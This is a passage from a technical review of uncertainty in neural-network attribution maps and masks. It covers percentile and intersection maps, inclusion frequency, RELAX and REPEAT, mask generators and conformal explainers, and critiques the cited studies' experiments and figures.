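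Even when the equation holds, the mean map explains the average of the outputs that the separate maps explain. These outputs are often the class scores that a network computes just before converting them to probabilities. The mean map then explains the average score, although most ensembles report the average probability. With dropout, the mean map explains the average output of the sub-networks, which generally differs from the output of the network with dropout switched off.

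### Standard deviation and coefficient of variation

The simplest measure of spread is the standard deviation of each pixel's score. The coefficient of variation divides it by the mean. This invented example has three pixels and five runs:

| Pixel | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 10 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
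| C | −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 15.6 |

If pixel A's scores are ten times pixel B's in every map, its standard deviation is also ten times larger, even though both pixels vary by the same proportion. A map of standard deviations therefore often looks much like the attribution map, and the most important regions appear the most uncertain.

The coefficient of variation corrects for size, but it becomes huge when the mean is close to zero. Pixel C barely matters in any run, yet it looks over a hundred times more uncertain than A. The value is also sensitive to small changes in the scores. If C's last score were 0.15 instead of 0.25, its mean would be −0.01 and its coefficient of variation −12.8. At 0.20, the mean would be zero and the coefficient undefined. Most photographs contain many pixels like C, so a map of this measure can be brightest in the background. The usual remedies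 are to add a small constant to the denominator or leave out pixels with a small mean, but the map then depends on the constant or cut-off chosen.

The two measures can also disagree about which feature is more uncertain. In the earlier dropout network with two hidden units, $x_1$ had a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, while $x_2$ had a mean and standard deviation of 1. $x_1$ therefore has the higher standard deviation, but $x_2$ has the higher coefficient of variation, at 1 compared with 0.71.

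The mean and standard deviation do not describe the shape of the distribution. Suppose one pixel scores 0 in nine of ten networks and 10 in the tenth, while another scores −2 in five networks and 4 in the other five. Both pixels have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, but the first counts for the class in one network and has no effect in the rest, while the second counts against the class in half the networks and for it in the other half.

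### Percentile maps

*How Much Can I Trust You?* (Bykov, Müller and colleagues, 2020) proposes summarising the maps with percentiles, which keep some information about how scores vary between sampled networks. Its method, *Bayesian LRP*, computes an LRP map for each sampled network, sorts the scores at each pixel, and shows the score at a chosen percentile. With 100 maps, the 5th percentile is roughly the fifth-lowest score. A pixel that is positive at the 5th percentile is positive in at least 95% of the samples, while one that is positive at the 95th percentile may be positive in as few as 5%.

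For scores with a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the 5th percentile is about

$$\mu_i - 1.64\,\sigma_i,$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of pixel $i$'s score. A pixel with a positive mean therefore stays positive if its coefficient of variation is below about 0.61. By this formula, the three pixels in the table get 7.7, 0.77 and −0.25. A and B keep their order and relative size, and C ends up near zero instead of dominating the picture.

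The 95% refers to the sampled networks, not to the probability that the explanation is right. The result also depends on the number of samples and, if dropout produced them, on the dropout rate. Bykov and colleagues found 100 samples enough for coarse percentiles but expect the 1st percentile to need more. With ten samples, as in the polyp study, the 5th percentile is little more than the lowest score.

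A percentile map also may not resemble any single network's map, because each pixel's score can come from a different network. For the two kinds of network with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), the 5th-percentile map at the input (1, 1) is (0, 0) and the 95th-percentile map is (1, 1). Every network outputs 1, but the scores add up to 0 in the first map and 2 in the second. Someone who saw only the 5th-percentile map might conclude that the networks use neither feature.

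#### Bayesian LRP on digits and photographs

Bykov and colleagues tested the method on ordinary networks that already contained dropout layers, so they didn't need to retrain them. They ran a deletion test on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, replacing pixels with random values. The score of the correct class fell faster with the 5th- and 25th-percentile maps than with ordinary LRP over roughly the first 12% of pixels. After that the advantage disappeared, and they note that low percentiles are worse at finding moderately relevant pixels.

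The median map looked almost the same as ordinary LRP and did about as well in the test. Combining many maps therefore does not by itself explain the improvement, which seems to come from ranking pixels with variable scores lower. Bykov and colleagues suggest that noise in ordinary LRP maps ranks some less relevant pixels above the most relevant ones.

They repeated the test with VGG16 on 300 ImageNet photographs from ten classes, using 100 dropout samples per image. The 5th percentile again identified the most relevant pixels better than ordinary LRP. As with the polyp images, all the maps shared the same convolutional layers, so the percentiles reflect only variation in the last layers.

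One of the photographs shows a castle with a gas lamppost in front. Ordinary LRP gave both positive scores, but the lamppost's scores were negative in the 5th-percentile map. Bykov and colleagues conclude that the lamppost's relevance is uncertain, which is true in the sense that its score changes sign between sub-networks. The full network may still rely on the lamppost, since the ordinary map gives it a positive score. Running the network again with the lamppost removed from the photograph would help test this.

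### Intersection and union maps

Bykov and colleagues (2021) extended percentile maps to other attribution methods. They call a low-percentile map (the 5th by default) an *intersection*, because it keeps what nearly all the networks use, and a high-percentile map (the 95th by default) a *union*, because it also includes what only a few use. Another map shows the share of networks in which a pixel's score exceeds a small threshold, much like the inclusion frequency used for masks.

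To test these maps, they put MNIST digits on randomly chosen photographs. The background carries no information about the digit, so a good map should highlight the digit itself. They obtained 100 LRP maps for each of 10,000 images in three ways:

- an ensemble of 100 separately trained networks
- Monte Carlo dropout
- the *Laplace approximation*, which draws weights from a bell-shaped distribution around those of one trained network, wider in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the loss.

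The table gives two scores for each. *Mass* is the share of all positive attribution that falls on the digit. *AUC* is the probability that a random digit pixel has a higher score than a random background pixel, so 0.5 is chance level. This AUC is not the area under a deletion curve. Random maps had a mass of 0.25.

| Map | Ensemble: AUC | Ensemble: mass | Laplace: AUC | Laplace: mass | Dropout: AUC | Dropout: mass |
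|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | – | 0.54 | 0.846 | 0.53 | 0.918 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.9358 | 0.50 | 0.851 | 0.51 | 0.914 |
| Intersection | 0.16 | 0.9999 | 0.15 | 0.783 | 0.17 | 0.988 |
| Union | 0.88 | 0.774 | 0.86 | 0.700 | 0.86 | 0.870 |
| Share above threshold | 0.79 | 0.898 | 0.78 | 0.794 | 0.71 | 0.937 |

With the ensemble, practically all of the intersection's positive attribution was on the digit, compared with about 94% for the average map. A pixel with positive attribution in nearly all of 100 separately trained networks is almost certainly part of the digit. The union had the highest AUC in all three cases, but more of its attribution was on the background.

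#### Why the intersection has such a low AUC

The intersection's AUC of 0.16 means that digit pixels usually score lower than background pixels. Bykov and colleagues explain the value by saying that the map doesn't cover the whole digit, but poor coverage alone can't produce an AUC this low. If the map gave positive scores to a few digit pixels and zero to everything else, the AUC would be slightly above 0.5.

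The likely reason is that scores vary more on the digit than on the background. Suppose every pixel has a mean score of 0, and the standard deviation is 1 on the digit and 0.1 on the background. At the 5th percentile, digit pixels score about −1.64 and background pixels about −0.16, so the AUC is 0. At the 95th percentile the signs are reversed, and the AUC is 1. The average map is 0 everywhere, so it doesn't show where the digit is. The real AUCs look like a weaker version of this pattern, at 0.16 for the intersection, 0.50 for the average and 0.88 for the union. Much of the union's high AUC may reflect the larger spread of scores on the digit, rather than agreement that those pixels support the class.

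#### The Laplace result

With the Laplace approximation, the intersection had a *lower* mass than the average map, at 0.783 compared with 0.851. The standard deviation across images helps to explain this. It was 0.407, and the largest possible value for shares between 0 and 1 with this mean is

$$\sqrt{0.783 \times (1-0.783)} \approx 0.412.$$

The share must therefore have been close to 1 for most images and close to 0 for about a fifth, with few in between. Perhaps no pixel in the low-scoring images stayed positive at the 5th percentile, and the software counted their share as zero. The intersection would then usually be either very accurate or empty. An empty map is a reasonable result when the sampled networks disagree, but it lowers the average score as an error would.

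### Highlighting tumours

Bykov and colleagues also applied percentile maps to lung tissue in their 2021 paper. They trained a VGG16 network with added dropout layers to recognise cancer in small image patches, using slides from 200 cases at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The network classified 87% of the test patches correctly. For the patches with cancer, they compared the maps with cancer cells that experts had marked.

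The AUC rose steadily with the percentile, from 0.60 at the 1st to 0.68 at the median and 0.72 at the 99th. The average map had an AUC of 0.66, and the single network's ordinary map had an AUC of 0.65. These differences are small compared with the variation between images, which had a standard deviation of about 0.17.

Bykov and colleagues suggest using low percentiles to show pathologists the regions where the network is most certain, and high percentiles for screening, where missing a tumour is worse than marking healthy tissue. Their results support the second use better than the first, because AUC does not measure whether the few pixels that remain in a low-percentile map are mostly cancerous. The mass score would measure this, but they report it only for the digits. No pathologist used the maps to make a diagnosis, so their effect on medical decisions is unknown.

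### Localisation and the watermark

AUC and mass both measure *localisation*, which is how well a map matches the object in the image. Bykov and colleagues state the underlying assumption that if a network predicts "cat", parts of the cat are responsible. This is plausible for digits on random backgrounds, because the background can't help the network. It is less certain for images of cancer, since tissue around a tumour may also contain evidence.

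An experiment by Bykov and colleagues with horse photographs shows how the assumption can fail. Some horse photographs in the Pascal VOC 2007 dataset have a watermark in the corner, and earlier researchers had found that networks learn to recognise horses by it. This is known as the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its master's body language. Bykov and colleagues trained a VGG16 network on the dataset and drew dropout samples. The watermark had a high score even in the 5th-percentile map, so nearly all the sub-networks treated it as evidence for "horse". They found the same for the rider in another photograph.

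As in the earlier example of the car on a road, a faithful map that highlights the watermark would score poorly on a localisation test. Checking whether the map is faithful would require removing the watermark and seeing whether the score for "horse" falls.

The example also shows that a stable attribution can reveal a bad reason for a prediction, in this case the watermark. An engineer could use the 5th-percentile map to find such reasons, because it separates consistent reliance on the watermark from an artefact that appears in only a few maps. The same map would mislead a user who took "certain" to mean "correct".

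### Grouping similar maps

Means and percentiles treat each pixel separately, so they can't show that the maps fall into groups. If half the networks recognise trousers by the waistband and half by the gap between the legs, the average map highlights both, just as it would if every network used both. Clustering the maps can distinguish these cases.

Bykov and colleagues adapted a method called SpRAy, which others had developed to compare explanations of many different images. They applied it to many maps of one image:

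1. Rescale the maps and reduce their resolution, so that small shifts in position matter less.
2. Connect each map to its $k$ most similar maps. Set $M_{ij} = 1$ if maps $i$ and $j$ are connected and 0 otherwise.
3. Compute the matrix $L = D - M$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the number of connections of each map.
4. Find the eigenvalues of $L$. The number of zero eigenvalues is the number of completely separate groups, and several values near zero followed by a jump suggest groups with few links between them.
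5. Assign the maps to that number of groups, and average the maps in each.

For example, if there are four maps, with map 1 connected only to map 2 and map 3 only to map 4, the eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The two zeros correspond to the two pairs.

For a picture of trousers from Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the method divided the dropout samples' maps into seven groups. Bykov and colleagues interpreted each group as a prediction strategy and the group's share of the maps as the strategy's strength.

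The evidence does not fully support that interpretation. Le Folgoc and colleagues showed that the peaks of the dropout distribution are always the trained weights with some of them set to zero. If one unit has a large effect on the map and dropout removes it half the time, the maps may split into two groups even though the network learned only one strategy. The groups' sizes would then depend on the dropout rate. In the journal version of the paper, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2025) are more cautious and do not claim to have identified the true modes of decision-making. Clustering the maps of separately trained networks would better test whether training leads to several strategies.

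### How people read these displays

The colour scale can make a mathematically sound summary misleading. In their 2020 experiments, Bykov and colleagues scaled the colours of each map separately, so the most positive pixel in each map was always the strongest red. A 5th-percentile map with a highest score of 0.02 would therefore look as intense as a 95th-percentile map with a highest score of 2. Viewers could compare the locations of red areas across maps, but not the sizes of the scores.

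Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) avoid this in their review *Uncertainty in XAI* by using one colour scale for all the percentile maps. They computed the maps for a photograph of a wild bee from 500 dropout runs. The same regions stood out at every percentile, which they interpret as a highly confident explanation. They contrast this with a different bee, whose maps varied widely. But for that bee they kept the network fixed and hid up to three quarters of the pixels. The contrast may therefore come from the type of change or the choice of photograph. A large change to the input can easily produce more variation than dropout does, even if both explanations are equally reliable.

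The review found a lack of studies on how people respond when they see the uncertainty of an explanation. Evidence on related questions is mixed. In one study it cites, people trusted a system less when explanations accompanied the confidence of its predictions. In another, people misidentified more digits after researchers hid the pixels whose attributions had low uncertainty. This suggests that these pixels carried useful information, but Chiaburu and colleagues note that such artificial tasks don't show whether displaying uncertainty helps people make decisions.

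#### Showing or suppressing uncertainty

*Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) reports the most detailed experiment, though it studies uncertainty in the input, whereas dropout and ensembles vary the network. Participants acted as wine inspectors. A system predicted each wine's quality from five chemical measurements, two of which were imprecise, and LIME explained the prediction with a score for each measurement. The researchers varied the imprecise measurements at random to see how much the scores changed.

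They first showed this variation with violin plots, which draw the whole distribution as a shape. In a pilot study, many people without technical training struggled to read them, so the main study used a plain number such as ±1.0, meaning the true value had a 90% chance of lying within that range.

In interviews with twelve people, most understood the numbers but used them in different ways. Some looked at the lower end of the range to be safe, and others looked at the upper end to justify accepting a wine. One participant believed that a low vinegar reading should improve a wine's score, but the system had given it −0.1 ± 1.0. She used the range to justify treating the score as positive and raised her estimate of the wine's quality by 1. Others felt that the system had become less certain, although the ± numbers only showed where the uncertainty they had already seen came from.

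The analysis of the main experiment included 131 people, who each judged 15 wines with each of two versions of the system. Showing the uncertainty of the scores increased the average time per wine from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds, but did not significantly improve correct decisions, trust, confidence or perceived helpfulness. People who said they tolerated uncertainty well stayed closer to the system's estimate than those who didn't, differing from it by an average of 2.1 points compared with 3.6.

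Another version *suppressed* the uncertainty by moving attribution away from the imprecise measurements and towards the others. With this version, participants made about 13.9 correct decisions out of 15, compared with 12.6 for the ordinary explanation, and trusted the system more. However, Wang and colleagues had selected only wines for which the system's prediction was on the correct side of the threshold, so anything that made people follow the system would improve their results. The experiment can't show whether seeing the uncertainty helps people notice when the system is wrong, which is one of the main reasons for displaying it.

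Suppression can also make an explanation less faithful to the model. If the model relies heavily on an imprecise alcohol reading, a faithful explanation must give alcohol a high score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the suppressed version could lead users to think such a measurement hardly affects the prediction. In their study, participants could switch back to the original scores.

Greater trust is also a poor measure of success because explanations can make people rely more on an AI system whether or not it is right. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites several studies that found this effect, although in other studies explanations reduced excessive reliance.

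Even experienced users may misunderstand which uncertainty a display shows. *FINCH* (2025), a tool that visualises how features interact, shows the uncertainty of its explanations. In a small user study, one participant initially thought it showed the uncertainty of the model's prediction, although all the participants had a lot of experience with machine learning. A label such as "variation between explanations from 100 networks" would make that mistake less likely than the word "uncertainty" alone.

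## How is confidence assigned to a mask?

A binary mask either includes a pixel or leaves it out, so confidence in an included pixel depends on whether the mask would still include it if we sampled another network. The standard deviation of the pixel's attribution score doesn't measure this, because a score can vary widely but always stay above the cut-off for selection, or vary only slightly but cross it repeatedly.

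### Inclusion frequency

The natural measure is the share of samples whose mask includes the feature, or its *inclusion frequency*. With dropout or an ensemble, the procedure has three steps:

1. Compute an attribution map with each sampled network, for the same class each time.
2. Turn each map into a binary mask by keeping the scores above a threshold.
3. Average the masks feature by feature.

Take two features, five samples and a threshold of 0.40:

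| Feature | Scores | Standard deviation | Inclusion frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.14 | 5 in 5 |
| B | 0.41, 0.39, 0.42, 0.38, 0.40 | 0.014 | 2 in 5 |

A's score varies ten times as much as B's, yet A is in every mask and B is in fewer than half. The coefficient of variation is also higher for A (0.20) than for B (0.035), even though only B's inclusion varies. For a feature with inclusion frequency $p$, the variance of its inclusion is $p(1-p)$, which is 0 for A and 0.24 for B, close to the maximum of 0.25.

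Five samples are very few for this purpose. A feature with a true frequency of 55% would still appear in all five masks about 5% of the time. Even appearing in all of ten masks suggests only that a feature's true frequency is above roughly 74%.

The result also depends on the threshold. At 0.65, A's inclusion frequency falls to 3 in 5 and B's to 0, so A is now the uncertain feature. At 0.37, both are always included. The treatment of ties also matters, because one of B's scores is exactly 0.40, and counting it as included at that threshold would raise B's frequency to 3 in 5. A percentile map lets the reader choose the threshold later, because a feature whose 5th percentile is above the threshold is in at least 95% of the masks.

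A fixed threshold produces larger masks for networks with larger scores. Keeping the top-scoring tenth of the pixels in each map avoids this, but a pixel can then leave the mask because a neighbouring pixel's score rose.

Like a mean map, an average of masks can't show that the samples fall into groups. If half the masks cover one of two cats and half cover the other, every cat pixel has an inclusion frequency of 0.5. Keeping only the pixels above 0.5 then leaves an empty mask, even though each sampled mask covers a whole cat.

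Statisticians have used selection frequencies for longer, and with a guarantee. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, run a variable-selection method on many random subsamples of the data and keep the variables that it selects most often. If each run selects $q$ of $d$ variables and we keep those with a frequency of at least $\pi$, the expected number of irrelevant variables that we keep is at most

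$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,d}.$$

With 10 variables selected out of 1,000 and a cut-off of 0.9, the bound is 0.125. According to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), the bound requires that every irrelevant variable be equally likely to be selected, and that relevant variables be more likely to be selected than irrelevant ones. *Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) does without these conditions, but instead bounds the number of kept variables that the original method would rarely select.

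None of this applies to dropout masks. Dropout doesn't resample the data, and pixels in the middle of a photograph probably don't have the same chance of being selected as pixels at the edge. An inclusion frequency of 0.9 from dropout therefore gives no upper bound on the number of wrongly included pixels.

### Comparing whole masks

The *Jaccard index* measures how well two masks agree by dividing the number of features in both masks by the number in at least one. Large masks tend to score higher by chance than small ones. Two random masks that each keep 50 of 100 pixels share about 25, which gives 25/75, or 0.33. If each keeps 10, they share about one, which gives 1/19, or 0.05.

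The *consistency index* corrects for this. For two masks of $k$ features out of $d$, with $r$ in common, *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) gives it as

$$\frac{rd-k^2}{k(d-k)}.$$

It is 1 for identical masks and 0 for an overlap at chance level, so both random pairs get 0.

*Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery* (2010) lists another option, which is to count the features on which two masks differ. If feature $i$ has inclusion frequency $p_i$, two independently sampled masks differ on it with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so the expected count is twice the sum of the per-feature variances.

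All three measures score a near miss the same as a complete miss. If two masks trace the same thin edge one pixel apart, their overlap is zero, although a person would call them the same explanation. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares measures that also count the selection of similar features. Over all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven features, the adjusted measures gave very different results from the unadjusted one. For images, comparing masks at a lower resolution is a substitute that takes little computation.

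### RELAX

Dropout and ensembles produce variation by changing the network, but some explainers produce it by hiding random parts of the input. *RISE*, which introduced the insertion and deletion tests, scores a pixel by the average class probability when that pixel is visible. *RELAX* (Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to networks that output no class, only a *representation*, which is the list of numbers a network turns an image into.

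RELAX multiplies the image by a random mask, computes the representation of the result, and measures its similarity $s_n$ to the representation of the full image. Write $m_{ni}$ for the value of mask $n$ at pixel $i$. As computed in the experiments, the pixel's importance and uncertainty are essentially a weighted mean and a weighted variance:

$$R_i = \frac{\sum_n m_{ni}\,s_n}{\sum_n m_{ni}}, \qquad U_i = \frac{\sum_n m_{ni}\,(s_n-R_i)^2}{\sum_n m_{ni}}.$$

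The masks start as random 7 × 7 grids of zeros and ones, which the program enlarges smoothly to the size of the image.

An invented image with two regions illustrates what $U$ measures. Suppose the similarity is 1 when both regions are visible, 0.8 with only the first, 0.4 with only the second, and 0 with neither. The first region has an importance of (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9 and the second (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3. Both importances are known exactly, because these are all the possible masks. The second region's standard deviation is three times as large because, when that region is visible, the similarity depends more on whether the other region is visible too, not because its importance is less certain.

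More masks therefore make $R$ more precise without shrinking $U$. The example may also explain why the main object in RELAX's pictures tends to have low uncertainty. If showing the object is enough to keep the similarity high, hiding parts of the rest of the image makes little difference.

The precision of $R$ depends on the number of masks. For a version that divides by the number of masks $N$, Wickstrøm and colleagues prove that the error stays below $t$ with probability $1-\delta$ if

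$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

They use 3,000 masks and state that this keeps the error below 0.01 with 99% probability. By their own formula, 3,000 masks keep it below only about 0.03 with that probability, and reaching 0.01 would take about 26,500 masks.

*U-RELAX* filters the importance map by setting to zero any pixel whose uncertainty is above the image's median, much like the filter for clinical time series. The main test used one network trained with labels and two trained without them, using SimCLR and SwAV. The faithfulness score is the correlation, in percent, between a pixel's attribution and how much a classifier's probability depends on that pixel.

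| Network | RELAX | U-RELAX |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 18.3 | 23.6 |
| SimCLR | 20.2 | 22.9 |
| SwAV | 21.3 | 18.3 |

Removing uncertain pixels helped in two cases and hurt in the third. The probabilities came from a separate classifier, AlexNet, so the test measures whether the maps find pixels that AlexNet needs, not whether they are faithful to the networks under study. In a user study, 13 people each picked their favourite explanation for each of ten images. RELAX got 79 of the 130 votes and U-RELAX got 29, so people mostly preferred the map that kept the uncertain pixels.

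### REPEAT

Three years later, Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024), in *REPEAT*, objected to this kind of uncertainty estimate. Suppose a pixel counts as important if its score exceeds 2, and two pixels score 5.6 ± 0.1 and 5.6 ± 1.2. A variance map marks the second as far more uncertain, but its score is three standard deviations above the threshold, so both pixels are almost certainly important.

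REPEAT treats each pixel's importance as a yes-or-no variable. It runs RELAX ten times with fresh random masks, thresholds each map at its own mean, and combines the results. Using the mean worked about as well as three more elaborate ways of choosing a threshold, with localisation scores between 0.704 and 0.708 for all four. Otsu's method, one of the three alternatives, produced maps that changed more when the image changed slightly.

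REPEAT multiplies each "yes" by the pixel's score divided by the highest score in that map, averages the products to get a weighted inclusion frequency $\bar p$, and reports $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ as the uncertainty. This weighting can undo the argument that motivates the method, because a feature that is always selected can come out as more uncertain than one that is not. Suppose the highest score in every map is 1 for features A and B above. Feature A is always included, but its weighted average is 0.7, so its uncertainty is 0.21. REPEAT counts ties as included, so B's weighted average is 0.246 and its uncertainty is 0.19.

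The distortion is probably small with RELAX, because RELAX scores hardly differ across an image. Entropy is highest when all values are equal, and its maximum for a 224 × 224 image is 10.82. RELAX maps reach this maximum on one of the datasets, so the weights there are all close to 1. The distortion could matter more with Kernel SHAP, which Wickstrøm and colleagues also tried, because its scores vary more.

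#### Tests on unfamiliar images

One experiment tested whether the uncertainty is higher for unfamiliar images (satellite images or small pictures of clothing from Fashion MNIST) than for familiar ones (everyday photographs). The table gives roughly the probability that an unfamiliar image has higher uncertainty than a familiar one, for two common network designs, ResNet50 and the vision transformer (ViT).

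| Method | Satellite, ResNet50 | Satellite, ViT | Clothing, ResNet50 | Clothing, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.797 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.996 | 0.016 |
| RELAX | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| REPEAT | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

REPEAT does best, but it also fails in one case. A value of 0.000 means that RELAX separated the two groups perfectly in the wrong direction, and REPEAT did nearly the same for clothing with the transformer. Wickstrøm and colleagues suspect that the black background is the cause, because it is consistently unimportant and so lowers the total uncertainty. If so, the total depends on how many pixels lie near the threshold, which reflects the picture as much as the network's familiarity with it.

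REPEAT also passed a sanity check that the other methods failed. Uncertainty maps should be more spread out for a network with random weights than for a trained one. REPEAT's were, by 0.48 for ResNet50 and 0.13 for the transformer, while the differences for the other methods were between −0.07 and −0.23. In another test, images that an attacker had altered to spoil training could be detected from the uncertainty but not from the importance scores.

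These results support using REPEAT to detect unusual inputs. They give weaker support for choosing yes-or-no importance over variance, because no baseline used the standard deviation across the same ten RELAX maps. No experiment compared the effects of deleting high-certainty and low-certainty pixels, either. REPEAT's explanations were no better than RELAX's at finding the object (both scored 0.86 on one dataset) and were more sensitive to small changes in the image (0.22 compared with 0.01). A threshold makes this sensitivity likely, because a tiny change can switch a pixel between important and unimportant.

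The network and the image stay fixed across REPEAT's ten runs, and only RELAX's random masks change. REPEAT's certainty therefore depends partly on the number of masks per run. With enough masks, all ten runs would agree about every pixel that is not exactly at the threshold, and their inclusion frequencies would become 0 or 1. Wickstrøm and colleagues reduced the number of masks per run to about 1,000, partly to make the runs differ more.

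### Networks that output masks

A *mask generator* is a second network that learns to produce a mask in a single pass, which is faster than searching for one or averaging thousands of random ones. *Explanatory Masks for Neural Network Interpretability* (2019) describes an early version. Its generator takes some internal features of the network being explained, which is frozen, and is trained to produce masks that let that network still classify the masked image correctly. The generator in *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) outputs a separate mask for every class.

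Møller, Igel and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NEM-U*, use the same design to explain representations. For an image $x$ with mask $m$, their training objective is

$$\lambda_1\, D(x, x_{\text{masked}}) + \lambda_2 \sum_i m_i + B,$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two representations and $B$ penalises masks that are neither clearly in nor clearly out. The second term keeps the mask small. They chose $\lambda_1 = 1.5$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$ by looking at the masks.

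A generator often outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pixel's brightness to keep. A value of 0.6 keeps 60%. This number shouldn't be read as a probability, because nothing in training ties it to how often another generator would select that pixel. The frozen network's own probability doesn't measure confidence in the mask either. In an example from *EXP-CAM* (2025), a mask that kept only about 5% of a dog photograph raised the network's confidence from 0.26 to 0.53. The remaining pixels suffice for the label, but the higher number doesn't make the mask more certain.

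The newest generator, *Ra-NEM*, ranks all pixels instead of choosing one set. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train it by drawing a random number $k$, keeping the top $k$ pixels, and rewarding a high probability for the original class. Over many draws, this amounts to optimising the insertion and deletion tests directly. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 on insertion score minus deletion score across four image classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE, and took 0.004 seconds rather than 12.8. Its training objective is nearly the same as the test, which gives it an advantage, but it also did best on a separate test of how few pixels must change to alter the label. It ranked only fifth on the classifier VGG16. Møller and colleagues also note that a generator predicts the important region without checking it, so it sometimes highlights the wrong one.

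An uncertainty estimate would be useful here, but there seems to be no published work that applies dropout or an ensemble to a mask generator. Ra-NEM uses random noise in training and then returns a single ranking for each image. Others have trained ensembles of explainers on resampled data, but those explainers output attribution scores rather than masks.

The experiment would be easy to run. Training ten generators beside one frozen classifier would show how much the masks depend on the generator. Retraining the classifier too, with a new generator for each copy, would also capture the variation between classifiers. Turning on dropout in the classifier alone would give results that are harder to interpret, because the generator takes the classifier's internal features as input and was never trained on them with units missing.

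The closest existing work concerns graphs, such as molecules, where a mask selects edges instead of pixels. According to *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), *PGExplainer* trains a network to predict the probability that each edge is important. *BetaExplainer* (2024) instead learns a Beta distribution for each edge's importance. Two edges can both have a mean importance of 0.5, but Beta(2, 2) has a standard deviation of 0.22 and Beta(20, 20) has one of 0.08. This spread comes from a single fit to one trained network, so it doesn't measure how the importances would change if the network were retrained.

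### Masks with a guarantee

Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, attach a formal guarantee to a mask by computing a p-value for the region that a thresholded map selects. Because the region is chosen from the same image it is tested on, an ordinary test would find too many significant regions, and their method corrects for that. *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (2023) explains that the test compares the average pixel value inside the region with the average outside, so a bright watermark would pass whether or not the network relied on it.

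*Conformal explainers* make a promise about the network instead. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, choose the size of the mask so that the network's prediction survives at a rate set by the user, say 95%, when only the masked region remains visible:

1. Set aside some calibration images and compute an attribution map for each.
2. For each one, find the highest threshold at which the pixels above it are enough to reproduce the network's original label. The other pixels get the average colour.
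3. Sort these thresholds and pick one low enough that about 95% of the calibration images have a threshold at least as high.
4. For a new image, keep every pixel whose score reaches the chosen threshold.

No human labels are needed, because the target is the network's own prediction. The proof uses the same ranking argument as the proof for conformal explanation intervals, so the new image must come from the same source as the calibration images.

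The guarantee holds on average over images. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (2025) stresses this for a related kind of mask, whose guarantee applies to the procedure over many repetitions and not to individual pixels. The guarantee also no longer holds if the new images come from another camera or hospital.

#### A gap in the proof

Alkhatib and Lowry's proof shows that the chosen threshold is usually no higher than the new image's own. It also assumes, without saying so, that the label stays the same at every threshold below the image's own. This assumption can fail because a lower threshold shows more of the picture, which can change the label. A dog's head alone may give "dog", the head with part of a sofa "sofa", and the full picture "dog" again. Recording the highest threshold below which the label *never* changes would remove the need for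 this assumption, but would make the masks larger.

The results fit this explanation. Alkhatib and Lowry tested five explainers on a ResNet50 classifier, selecting either single pixels or *superpixels* (patches of similar neighbouring pixels). The table averages their results over five datasets at a target of 95%. It omits a sixth dataset, of playing cards, because that dataset's row in the paper's comparison of explainers repeats figures from another table.

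| Explainer | Pixels: share of image kept | Pixels: label preserved | Superpixels: share of image kept | Superpixels: label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 54% | 89% | 47% | 93% |
| Saliency | 82% | 88% | 58% | 92% |
| GradientSHAP | 92% | 85% | 57% | 92% |
| Gradient times input | 93% | 85% | 59% | 92% |
| KernelSHAP | 97% | 98% | 95% | 95% |

The superpixel columns use scores that were first rescaled within each image. Four of the five explainers miss the target on average, by 2 or 3 percentage points with superpixels and by 6 to 10 with single pixels. Scattered pixels don't look like a real photograph, so the label may change back and forth more often as pixels are added.

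FastSHAP, a network trained to estimate Shapley values in one pass, usually needs the smallest regions, but on a dataset of 102 kinds of flowers it kept 90% of the image while gradient times input kept 83%. The user can get a smaller mask by accepting a lower reliability target. On a dataset of ten kinds of animals, FastSHAP's superpixel masks covered 52% of the image at a target of 99%, 27% at 95% and 15% at 85%.

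KernelSHAP meets the target, but its masks don't explain the predictions. On the animal images, its superpixel masks kept 94.4% of the picture on average, with a standard deviation of 0.23. That is the largest standard deviation possible for that mean, so the mask must have been nearly the whole image about 94% of the time and nearly empty otherwise. A mask of the whole image always preserves the prediction, so the preservation rate is only informative alongside the size of the mask. Even when a small mask preserves the prediction, it shows only that its region is *sufficient* for the label, and the network may still have used other parts of the full picture.

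## What uncertainty remains when the network is fixed?

A bank that wants to check the reasons for one refusal needs to explain only the network that made it. That explanation can still vary, because LIME and KernelSHAP draw altered inputs at random and users can choose different baselines or comparison classes. The linear model that LIME fits, called a *surrogate*, may also match the network poorly.

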